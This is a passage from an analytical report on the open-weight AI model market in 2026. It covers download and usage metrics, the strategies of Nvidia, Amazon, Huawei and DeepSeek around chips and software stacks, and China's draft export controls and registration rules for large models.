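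Hugging Face counts a download whenever a computer requests a model's files. A program that tests software every night may fetch the same small model hundreds of times, while a bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds only one download. This favours small models, and those with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. In February 2026 six small Qwen3 models had as many downloads as all models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

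To correct for size, Lambert and Brand compare each model's downloads with those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age. The Chinese lead is less clear by this measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 20 times the downloads of its benchmark after 180 days, while DeepSeek V3.2 never reached its benchmark. But Zhipu's GLM-5 had 20 times the downloads of its benchmark after 30 days.

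Derivatives show a little more commitment than downloads, since someone had to do some training. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1 per cent in January 2024 to 69 per cent in February 2026. Lambert and Brand exclude derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that only repackage a model to run on a laptop. The figure still depends on people uploading their work and labelling its source, which a company with a commercial product has no reason to do. Downloads can also far outnumber derivatives. MiniMax reports that people downloaded H3 more than 24 million times in its first month and published just over 300 derivatives.

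OpenRouter measures actual use, but mostly by developers who like to compare models and watch prices. Free trials such as Ox Alpha swell its totals. The Chinese share also depends on which models are included in the total. Lambert and Brand's 72.7 per cent is a share of the tokens that went to the ten most-used open models. OpenRouter's own study, which counted closed models too, found that Chinese open models reached nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of late 2025, well above the year's average. By mid-2026, according to TMTPost, Chinese models handled over 60 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic. None of these figures include the much larger number of people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly.

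Research papers provide a check that doesn't depend on any platform. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found Qwen in 22.0 per cent of the papers that used a single family of models. That was half of all the open-weight choices, so about 56 per cent of those papers used a closed family. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9 per cent and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7. Researchers need models they can inspect and alter, so they probably favour open weights more than businesses do.

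### How much of it is lock-in

A developer who uses a model through an API can often switch to another by editing one line of code and repeating some tests. Most people on OpenRouter use models this way, so companies there have not had lock-in to protect their shares, which change very quickly. Llama had 37.4 per cent of open-model tokens in January 2025 and had dropped out of the top ten by August. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6 per cent in June 2025 to 31.1 per cent the following January. A model that the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2 per cent a month later.

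Someone who has fine-tuned a model has more to lose by switching, as Llama's users found. Shares of new derivatives do change more slowly. Llama's share took 18 months to fall from 44 per cent to 11, and Llama and Gemma each still held about 10 per cent at the end of that period despite having few new releases. But these figures count new projects, whose developers could choose any model, so the slow change probably reflects familiar tools and habits more than the difficulty of moving a finished product. The companies that would find moving hardest keep their derivatives private, so we don't know how large this kind of lock-in is.

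Even where lock-in exists, it ties the user to a model and hardly at all to the company that made it. Alibaba gains if a firm that has fine-tuned Qwen3 later wants a newer Qwen or decides to rent Alibaba's computers. But it has no equivalent of Google's Play Store to keep a company in Brazil or Germany as a customer if that company already rents its servers from Amazon.

The cloud companies are better placed to keep such customers. 中国新闻周刊's *杨植麟，要跟美国巨头“算账”* (2026) notes that a business on Amazon's cloud can switch between Claude, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi without moving its data or applications. This weakens Moonshot's position in the revenue talks, because a host that finds 30 per cent too high can steer its customers to another open model that costs it nothing.

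Zhipu faces a different risk because it increasingly depends on its ten largest customers. Their daily use grew 98-fold between the start of 2026 and August, more than twice as fast as use of the platform as a whole. These customers could also save the most by downloading GLM and running it themselves, but so far they have stayed even though Zhipu doubled its prices.

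## Chip makers and clouds: Nvidia, Amazon and Huawei

Zhipu and Moonshot need some of the people who download their models to become paying customers. Companies that sell chips or rent out computers can earn money from free models more easily, because everyone who runs a model needs a computer. This is partly why Nvidia, Amazon and Huawei give away models or software. How much each company gains depends on whether people run the free model on its hardware.

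### What it takes to run downloaded weights

Weights are only a file of numbers, and a user needs software that can read the file, among other things, to get answers from them. Most publishers use safetensors, a format designed by Hugging Face. Unlike some older formats, it can't carry hidden programs that run when someone opens the file. People who run models on their own computers often prefer GGUF, the format of the llama.cpp program, which packs everything into one file and usually rounds the numbers to save memory. Anyone can convert a model from one format to the other. Unsloth AI's *NVIDIA-Nemotron-3.5-Bolt-74B-A9B-GGUF*, for example, is an outside company's conversion of an Nvidia model.

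A language model only continues text, so software must first turn a conversation into one string, using a chat template that specifies the markers for where each turn begins. The developer fixes these markers during training, and a model can answer badly if someone uses the wrong ones. But the template comes with the weights, and Nvidia's instructions for its Nemotron 3.5 Lightning model show how to apply it with a single command.

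Serving software loads the weights onto the chips and handles many people's requests at once. The best-known open-source programs are vLLM and SGLang. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reports that the teams behind them have started companies, Inferact and RadixArk, which have each raised hundreds of millions of dollars. When DeepSeek released its V4 Pro model in April 2026, both programs ran it on Nvidia chips without extra work.

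An app sends a model requests in a fixed format, which names the model and includes the conversation so far. OpenAI designed the usual format for its own closed service. Rivals copied it so that OpenAI's customers could try their services without rewriting their apps, and llama.cpp can start an "OpenAI-compatible server" on a user's own machine. The US Supreme Court gave such copying some legal support in 2021, when it held that Google's use of Java's interface in Android was fair use.

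OpenAI set a standard without publishing any weights because it had most of the early customers. The standard gives OpenAI little control, since customers can leave more easily when every rival accepts the same layout.

The remaining software depends on the chip. Developers write most models in PyTorch, a free toolkit for describing calculations without tying them to particular hardware. PyTorch then calls kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on one kind of chip. Nvidia's CUDA supplies the kernels for its chips and the tools to write new ones. CUDA is free, but it is mostly closed and works only on Nvidia hardware. Its licence also forbids decompiling CUDA programs to translate them for other makers' chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN (Compute Architecture for Neural Networks).

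| Layer | Who controls it | What a change costs |
|---|---|---|
| File format (safetensors, GGUF) | Hugging Face; the llama.cpp project | running a conversion program |
| Chat template | the model's developer | nothing if the model changes too, since each brings its own |
| Serving software (vLLM, SGLang) | open-source projects with companies behind them | new settings and tests |
| Request format | OpenAI designed it, and anyone can copy it | small edits to an app |
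| Programming layer (CUDA, CANN) | Nvidia; Huawei | months of specialist work for a large new model |
| Chip | Nvidia, Huawei, Amazon and others | buying or renting different machines |

Only CUDA and CANN, of the standards in the table, tie their users to a product the owner sells. Kernels written for CUDA need an Nvidia chip, and kernels written for CANN need a Huawei one. Hugging Face can't charge anyone for using safetensors, and the same is true of OpenAI's request format.

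### Nvidia and Nemotron

Nvidia was giving away software to sell chips long before it published a language model. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president, recalls in a January 2026 interview with Interconnects, *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro*, that Nvidia's chief scientist visited Berkeley in 2006 and urged students to try CUDA. Catanzaro, then one of those students, rewrote part of a machine-learning program in about 15 minutes, and it ran about 200 times as fast as the version for an ordinary processor.

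More than 500 technical staff work on Nemotron, Nvidia's family of open language models. Nemotron 3 Nano, released in December 2025, has 31.6 billion weights, uses about 3.2 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 25 trillion tokens of text. Nvidia also published training code, recipes and datasets, including pretraining data, which few companies publish because it can expose them to lawsuits. These releases bring Nemotron closer to the stricter standard for open-source AI than Llama came.

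Catanzaro calls the project a "business decision", not charity, and gives two reasons for it. The first is that Nvidia has to choose years ahead which calculations its chips should speed up. Its customers have spent a lot to learn which ones matter and keep the answers secret, so Nvidia trains its own models to find out. The second is that Nvidia can sell more when more people build things with AI. Catanzaro says Nvidia's business is selling computer systems, so it can share techniques that a company selling models would keep secret.

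Only the second reason explains why Nvidia publishes the models. It could learn what its chips need from a model that it kept private.

The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn adds a motive that Catanzaro does not mention, which is that Nvidia's business is safer if AI spreads widely. In the quarter to 26 April 2026, three direct customers provided 54 per cent of Nvidia's revenue. Some of them may be server makers or distributors buying for others, but the largest users of AI chips are few and powerful, and several are replacing Nvidia's chips. Amazon says nearly a million of its own Trainium 2 chips serve Anthropic's Claude models, and Google designs its own chips too. A company with one enormous, stable model can afford to build a chip for it, but thousands of smaller companies with different models cannot. Open weights help AI spread to these smaller companies, and *NVIDIA Open Models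 Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries* (Briski, 2026) lists Nvidia's open models for robotics, biology and quantum computing as well as language.

This works only if the open model is good. Wallstreetcn argues that a weak model attracts only research projects, while a bank or a manufacturer needs a strong one before it will pay for its own chips. Nemotron has not reached that level in coding. On a test of software tasks from Amazon's businesses, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia's largest released model as of June 2026, solved 4.1 per cent, while the best open-weight model solved 65.4 per cent. Amazon ran the test and makes the winning model, but the gap is too large for bias to explain all of it.

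Nvidia plans a stronger successor, Nemotron 4. Employees expect its largest model to have at least a trillion weights, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia building 1-trillion-parameter Nemotron 4 to rival open AI models* (2026). Nvidia has since said that the first model in the family, Nemotron 4 Super, will arrive in early 2027, built with data and expertise from a coalition of other companies.

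As with driving software, Nvidia earns money when people choose somebody else's open model. Its engineers tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its newest chips, and Nvidia reports more than 150 tokens a second for each user. One reason for Nvidia to have its own model, even though American and Chinese developers already publish many good ones, is that a Chinese developer may tune its next model for another company's chips first. Nathan Lambert, who conducted the interview, suggested that Nvidia needs open models and research to work well with CUDA. Catanzaro answered that Nvidia was not trying to prevent competition, but agreed that it was "very self-interested" in staying close to researchers.

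The same motive affects safety. BNN Bloomberg notes that open models have no curbs on cybersecurity use, which drew attention after several hacks by AI agents in the summer of 2026. Kari Briski, an Nvidia vice president, replied that companies and countries need open models to strengthen their security, and Nvidia has formed a coalition to share safety tools. Nvidia may be sincere about both, but it earns the same from a chip whatever the buyer does with a model, and it loses no subscribers if one of its models helps a criminal. Apart from its reputation and the law, it has little commercial reason to hold back a risky model.

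### Amazon and Ergo

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. The model has 1.1 trillion weights and uses 55 billion of them for each token. Fried (2026) points out in *Amazon is entering the AI price wars* that Amazon can give Ergo away and still make money by running it. People can download the weights from Hugging Face or pay $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens to use Ergo through Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. For Kimi K3, Moonshot charges three times as much for input and five times as much for output.

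Amazon is in a weaker position than Nvidia, because Microsoft, Google and many smaller companies also rent out computers. In the earlier worked example with two sellers of computing, a free model helped the seller that hadn't paid for it as much as the one that had. The licence for Ergo, Amazon's open-weight model, partly addresses this problem. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that anyone can run, modify and redistribute the model for free, subject to a use policy. Like K3's licence, Ergo's requires companies that offer the model as a service to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. As reported, these terms protect Amazon only against rivals that sell the model ready to use, because a customer could still rent machines from Google and install Ergo there.

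Amazon's other advantage is speed. On its Trainium3 chips, Ergo produces more than 400 tokens a second, which Amazon says is more than twice as fast as comparable models. A second system, still in limited preview, reaches 2,200 tokens a second by using Trainium3 to process the request and a companion chip with very fast memory to generate the answer. A 10,000-token program that takes 25 seconds on the standard service would take less than five on this system. Someone who downloads Ergo gets the weights but not that setup. Amazon will also tune other companies' models for the new chip, according to *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026). Amazon's hardware therefore matters more to this strategy than Ergo does.

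The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in tests published by Amazon (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 is a closed model, and the other three are open-weight.

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI SWE (Amazon's private software tasks) | 65.4 | 58.6 | 4.1 | 85.3 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 3.7 | 71.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding agents) | 46.2 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 65.2 |
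| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 21.3 | 35.7 | 0.2 | 61.2 |

Ergo beats Kimi on Amazon's private test and loses to it on the three public ones. Amazon argues that the private test is the fairest because Amazon kept those tasks out of Ergo's training, while any developer may have prepared its models for the public tests. But the private tasks come from Amazon's own businesses, and Ergo's developers probably know that kind of work better than Moonshot's do.

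Ergo has a clearer advantage on cost. On the private test it averages $1.41 a task, against $1.58 for Kimi. That works out to about $2.16 per solved task for Ergo and $2.70 for Kimi. Opus 5.5 costs roughly ten times as much per task as Ergo, or about $16.50 per solved task. A company that can check answers cheaply and retry the failures might choose Ergo, but one that can't may find that Ergo's extra failures cost more than the model itself.

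Ergo's size also affects how far Amazon can enforce the use policy. On Bedrock, Amazon can end a customer's access. Someone who downloads the weights needs about 1.1 terabytes of memory at one byte per weight, which takes at least 14 Nvidia H100 chips, and most people would have to rent them. The rental company knows who is paying, though it doesn't normally see the questions and answers. Smaller models can be run without renting machines, so no rental company has a record of the user. Nvidia's 30-billion-weight Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, takes up about 15 gigabytes at half a byte per weight and can run on one good graphics card.

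### Huawei, CANN and DeepSeek

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's best chips, and Huawei's Ascend chips are the leading domestic replacement. Unlike Nvidia, Huawei had software that few programmers knew. In August 2025 it said it would open this software, called CANN, and earn its money from Ascend hardware. By the end of the year it had published most of the code, though it planned to open only the interfaces of the compiler, which translates programs into instructions for the chip. Nvidia keeps its equivalent, CUDA, mostly closed. This fits Katz and Shapiro's prediction that companies with large networks resist compatibility and those with small ones invite it.

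Publishing CANN did not by itself give programmers a reason to use it. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes a trade in which Huawei supplies chips to DeepSeek, which can't buy enough of them, and DeepSeek, with its popular models and skilled engineers, serves as the leading laboratory Huawei lacks to prove that its chips work. Hours after DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, Huawei said it had "fully adapted" its whole line of large Ascend systems to run the model, according to the South China Morning Post.

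On 30 September DeepSeek published Ascend versions of six of its programming tools. One of them, TileLang, lets engineers describe a kernel once and compile it for different chips. The Korean news site Wikitree, citing Reuters, reported that the Ascend tools correspond one to one with DeepSeek's Nvidia tools, but that DeepSeek gave no speed comparison.

On 1 December DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its V4.1 Flash model to customers on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), the average request over two hours contained about 98,000 tokens. Half of the answers began within 277 milliseconds, and each then arrived at about 138 tokens a second.

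According to DeepSeek's figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026), each chip read 929,600 input tokens a second, but 97.2 per cent of them were repeated text whose calculations the system had already stored. That left about 26,000 tokens a second for the chip to process. Each chip brought in about 118 yuan an hour at off-peak prices. Working out whether DeepSeek made a profit would also require the cost of the chip and its electricity.

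These numbers show that Ascend chips can run a busy commercial service, but not that they match Nvidia's. The 150 tokens a second that Nvidia reported were for V4-Pro, a larger model than Flash, and neither figure shows how many customers each chip served at once. In its V4 paper, DeepSeek tested one new method on both kinds of chip. zerofuturetech, in *DeepSeek V4*, reports a gain of 1.5 to 1.7 times on each, but that compares each chip with its own earlier speed, not with the other chip.

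*Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that one Nvidia chip does the work of four from Huawei. TrendForce, a market research firm, cites a Chinese estimate that puts Huawei's Ascend 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200. Both could be true if Liang meant Nvidia's latest chips, which are several times as fast as the H100.

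Supply is a bigger problem for Huawei than speed. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, September 2025) identified high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside an AI chip's processor, as the bottleneck. A year later, Shan and Patel found Huawei selling many variants of the 950 chip, with different amounts of memory and different numbers of processing cores, because only some of the parts it makes meet the full specification. Free models help a chip maker most when it can make more chips to meet the extra demand. Huawei can't yet do that, so for now it gains mainly programmers and experience.

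Training is harder than inference because thousands of chips must work together for weeks. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported in June 2026 that training on Chinese chips was still difficult. DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Ascend 950 chips in 2027 (Li, 2026, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*). If it succeeds, a leading Chinese developer could do without CUDA altogether.

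DeepSeek could have worked with Huawei privately and kept V4's weights closed, but Cheung and Wang argue that publishing them lets every Chinese chip maker tune its products for the same model. Publishing the weights also lets customers with their own Ascend machines run the model without DeepSeek. DeepInfer runs on Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips too and carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so DeepSeek is not tied to Huawei.

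### Changing the model and changing the chip

Suppose a company's coding assistant uses DeepSeek V4 Pro through an API, and the company wants to try Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Both services accept OpenAI's request format, so an engineer can switch by changing the address, access key and model name. The company then has to test the new model. besthub.dev's *DeepSeek V4 & Huawei Ascend 950PR* reports that one standard set of tests cost $1,071 to run on V4 Pro and $948 on Kimi K2.6. If the company had fine-tuned V4, it would also have to repeat that work on the new model, as Llama's users did. Without fine-tuning, the change might take a few days and cost about $1,000 in computing.

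Moving V4 from CUDA to CANN was a much larger job. besthub.dev's *Why DeepSeek V4 Can Run on Huawei Ascend* says DeepSeek spent several months rewriting low-level code, which few teams have the resources to do. The newsletter fundaai says developers usually design models around Nvidia's chips, while Ascend works best on large, regular blocks of calculation. A model that uses many small operations and moves data often can run on Ascend, but much more slowly until someone rewrites the kernels.

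According to besthub.dev, CANN now covers about 95 per cent of CUDA's functions, but the remaining 5 per cent includes some of the most heavily used operations. If those operations took up 60 per cent of a model's running time on CUDA, and untuned versions ran at a quarter of the speed, a job that took 100 seconds on CUDA would take 280 on CANN, with 40 for the covered operations and 240 for the rest. Engineers therefore have to tune the last 5 per cent by hand.

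DeepSeek has now done much of that work for its own models and published the result. A company that wants to run V4 on Ascend can use a version of vLLM for Huawei's chips, and besthub.dev shows the switch as a change to one line of code. The work falls to whoever moves a model first, and some of it has to be repeated when a developer designs a model with new kinds of operations. Nvidia still has the advantage with such models because serving software usually supports its chips from the first day. Amazon is also trying to make it easier to move models to its Trainium chips, and SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that PyTorch now works natively on them.

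Nvidia can give away Nemotron and keep CUDA closed because customers can switch models more easily than they can leave CUDA. A customer who drops Nemotron for Kimi probably keeps the same Nvidia chips, while one who drops CUDA stops buying them. Easy switching between models also helps people with bad intentions, because software set up for one company's open model will usually run another's with few changes.

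## Beijing: promoting open models and licensing the largest

DeepSeek's work on Huawei's chips helps the Chinese state, which wants an AI industry that American export controls can't hold back. Partly for this reason, the government has encouraged companies to publish their weights. In October 2026 it also proposed requiring companies to get a licence before releasing the largest models outside China, including by publishing their weights.

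### Why the state supports open weights

The Chinese government promoted "open source and openness" in its 2017 plan for AI, before today's language models existed. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the phrase then meant sharing software and research in general and now also refers to weights.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI+" plan. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes widespread adoption as the plan's organising principle. The State Council wants adoption of smart devices, AI agents and similar products to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. Free weights help adoption because a factory can adapt a model without paying its developer. The State Council also encourages universities to count open-source contributions towards students' credits.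 Two months later the Communist Party's proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, called for carrying out AI+ in full.

Another reason is the shortage of chips. Cheung and Wang report that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 per cent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Luong reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud providers. A Bank of America estimate for China was $98 billion, still far below the American figure.

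Publishing weights lets foreign users run the models on chips they supply themselves, but it doesn't give anyone more chips for training. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) argues that running models this way moves the cost to the countries that adopt them. A company like Moonshot saves less, because it earns most of its revenue from its API and still has to provide the computing for those customers.

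The government is also trying to ease the shortage directly. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes a state effort to organise scarce computing for model training, led in part by the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half.

Officials also want models that no foreign company can switch off. In a June 2026 article summarised by Cheung and Wang, the legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei compare the options for a sensitive user such as a bank. A closed Chinese model, unlike a closed foreign one, would keep the bank's data in the country and let Chinese officials inspect the system. But either supplier could cut the bank off, and the bank avoids that risk only if it holds the weights. The same reasoning applies to government offices and the army.

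### The two loops

Luong argues that open models strengthen China through two cycles. In the digital loop, free weights and low prices attract users around the world, those users improve the models and build tools for them, and the improvements attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use cheap AI and produce data that can't be found on the internet, which developers use to make better models for industry.

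The evidence for the digital loop is fairly strong. Qwen has the most derivatives, and Chinese models are cheap. Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on a general index of ability, but Kimi cost $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2 cost $4.81. Some of that price difference has other causes. Luong says that Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software and that the government subsidises access to models.

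For the physical loop, Luong points to China's large manufacturing base and to rules that treat data as a factor of production, like land or labour. Companies can record data as an asset on their balance sheets. Luong writes only that such data "may compound into advantages" that American developers can't easily copy.

The weakest part of the physical loop is getting the data back to the model's developer. A factory that runs Qwen on its own machines sends nothing to Alibaba unless it chooses to. Carmakers guard their driving recordings even from partners, and a company that counts its data as an asset has a reason to do the same, though it also has a reason to sell it. The loop doesn't strictly need open weights either, because a cheap closed model could also run in factories. But open weights make it easier for a manufacturer to adapt a model to a particular machine and to keep it running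 if the developer stops supporting it.

If Luong is right, American limits on advanced chips mainly affect the digital loop. A manufacturer needs far less computing power to use a finished model than a laboratory needs to train one, so the physical loop could continue under tight controls.

### Xi's speech and the new organisation

President Xi Jinping told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". During the conference, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based body. Its stated purposes include open-source collaboration and narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries in access to AI.

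Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which Beijing launched more than a decade ago to offer developing countries finance before a rival institution did. The bank has to arrange money for each project, whereas WAICO mainly offers access to models, most of which anyone can already download. Membership therefore adds little where the weights are public, though it could matter for technology that companies haven't published.

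Zhang Huibin, who teaches at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, and Xu argue that China might gain from open models because countries that receive good ones as a "digital public good" will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more persuasive than exporting rules on their own.

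Model weights can carry only some rules. The developer's training determines which requests the model refuses and how it treats political subjects, and Webster notes that Chinese developers build some political discipline into the weights. Users can fine-tune much of this away. A country that adopts Qwen mostly uses file and request formats that China did not set, and a government's rules on privacy or liability aren't in the weights. Zhang's idea is more plausible if Chinese companies also supply the computers and the training courses, or if WAICO's members agree on standards together.

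### Proposals for tiers

Xi also used the speech to call for efforts to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Webster warns against reading the line about open source as a complete endorsement, since Chinese leaders habitually pair development with security and had not decided how to balance them for open models. In September 2025, a leading Chinese standards body published the second version of its AI safety framework, which already showed growing concern about the abuse of open-source models, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025).

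Chinese legal scholars have mostly responded by proposing to sort models into tiers. Chen Bing of Nankai University presented one such plan in May 2026 at a discussion convened by the intellectual property court of China's supreme court. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file paperwork. Frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would not normally open core technology that affects national security.

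Another scholar, Huang Li, prefers a list of forbidden releases. It would include any model that could help people work out how to make parts of a chemical or biological weapon, or whose weights would help them find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's test depends on what a model can do, while Chen's depends mainly on how advanced or strategically important it is. Huang's list could therefore forbid the release of a small biology model that Chen would count as basic technology.

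A senior Zhipu engineer told Cheung and Wang that publishing the largest models changes little, because few people have the computers to run them at a scale that would threaten China. The United States has the computers, the engineer said, but it already has stronger models. This argument doesn't cover criminals who rent chips or use small models.

By early July 2026 the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, including unreleased ones, Reuters reported. Officials also raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as a national security offence. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from a Washington think tank, compares these talks with the controls that the US Commerce Department briefly placed on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities.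 People in the industry reportedly warned Chinese regulators about the effects of tighter controls, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies whose export it bans or restricts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances and need approval to export restricted ones. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

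The prohibited AI technologies include systems that generate and mutate malicious code. According to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), they also include large models trained on "core data" and highly capable agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. "Core data" is the Chinese legal term for the data most important to national security and the economy. Companies would need a licence to export tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities, or models of any size trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category.

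A large model would also need a licence if it met any one of three tests, as Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained on 22 October. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives them as follows:

- Its developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has more than 2 trillion weights.
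- Its capability ranks among the global top ten.

The draft still needs a final revision, but one requirement took effect immediately. MOFCOM's announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register with the commerce ministry before they export the listed technologies. This applies when a company transfers ownership abroad, licenses Chinese technology for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. Companies must also register exports they had begun but not finished by 16 October.

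The registration covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination country, the technology and its use, and the expected value. These details suit a contract with one buyer better than a file anyone can download. The main items on the ministry's list don't include any safety test results.

### Online service and transfer of the weights

The commerce ministry's spokesperson told the state news agency Xinhua that the rules depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. A company that answers a German customer's question using a model in China exports no technology, because the model stays in China, but installing the same model on the customer's servers counts as an export. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) therefore describes the rules as a change for companies that transfer or deploy a model abroad, and notes that people outside China were already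 using DeepSeek.

| What a company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | not a technology export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | not a technology export |
| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | can get an automatic licence |
| Publishes the weights | can get an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | needs an ordinary licence |
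| Shares technology that is already public | outside the rules |

Obtaining an ordinary licence is slow. Under a 2001 regulation, an exporter of restricted technology must get the ministry's provisional consent before negotiating seriously with a foreign buyer, and then apply again with the signed contract.

Under the rules in the table, a company needs an ordinary licence to give its weights to one foreign bank but can get an automatic one to give them to everyone. This is the wrong way round for safety, because a known customer can sign a contract and answer to a court, while the people who download a public file may be unknown. It makes more sense as industrial policy, since it keeps one foreign company from getting exclusive use of Chinese technology and protects the open releases that win users for Chinese developers and influence for China.

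It also gives a company that wants foreign business a reason to publish early. The rules don't cover weights that are already public, so agreements with foreign hosts, such as the ones Moonshot sought for K3, should not need a licence for the weights themselves.

### Applying the tests to Kimi K3

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 per cent over the size limit, so it would count as restricted even if it met neither of the other tests.

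K3 probably does not meet the computing test. It uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token, so about 50 billion of its weights are active at any time. Luong reports that Alibaba trained Qwen3-Max on 36 trillion tokens. If Moonshot used as many for K3, the rule of thumb applied earlier to Llama gives 6 × 50 billion × 36 trillion calculations, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, roughly a ninth of the limit. The true figure would be higher, because every token also passes through layers that all the experts share and because later training adds more computation. Without the size test, Chinese companies could build very large mixture-of-experts models and stay below the computing limit.

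K3 probably met the top-ten test when it came out, since Moonshot's own comparison placed it behind only two American models. But a model's rank depends on the choice of benchmarks, whether different versions of one model count separately, and the date, so a model can drop out of the top ten without any change to its weights. The top-ten test does cover small, efficient models that perform as well as the largest ones but fall below the numerical thresholds.

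However, the draft would not apply to K3, because its weights were already public. K3.1 Pro, which is equally large, is a better test of the registration duty, because Moonshot launched it a week after the duty began and had not published its weights before then. Moonshot published them within 13 days of the launch, compared with 11 days for K3, so the duty did not noticeably slow the release. Yuyuan Tantian's post of 22 October named only DeepSeek and MiniMax as registered companies, so it's unclear whether Moonshot registered too.

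### How automatic is automatic?

Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Both had done so within six days of the announcement. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, and the reports don't name the models, so outsiders can't tell which of the listed technologies the companies registered.

The wording affects whether registration is only a notice or also a permission. In answers to reporters carried by 凤凰网, the ministry said the purpose of registration is to learn what companies want to export and to guard against risks. A company that only has to inform the ministry can publish as soon as it has done so, but if registration gives a company the "rights" to publish, the ministry could presumably withhold them.

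Accounts of the permanent rules differ in a similar way. Yuyuan Tantian described licences for open releases as "immediate reporting and export", and the ministry's spokesperson said the rules would "basically" achieve this. Yicai Global wrote that open-source exports "could qualify" for automatic licensing, while Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), described the process as "simplified licensing". All four may describe the same procedure, but "basically" and "could" leave room for officials to hold back a particular model, and a company with a planned release date would want to know how often that will happen.

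The list of restricted technologies is also unclear about general-purpose coding models, because a strong one can find software vulnerabilities even if its developer didn't build it for that. If officials treat such a model as a vulnerability-finding tool, they could restrict many models well below the size and computing limits. If they count only purpose-built tools, a general model with the same skill could leave China freely.

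Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, lawyers who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some AI items after the first draft and answered many of the companies' concerns. The public could comment until 15 November. The ministries had not published a final catalogue by early December, so companies still had to register.

### Closing the models or managing their release

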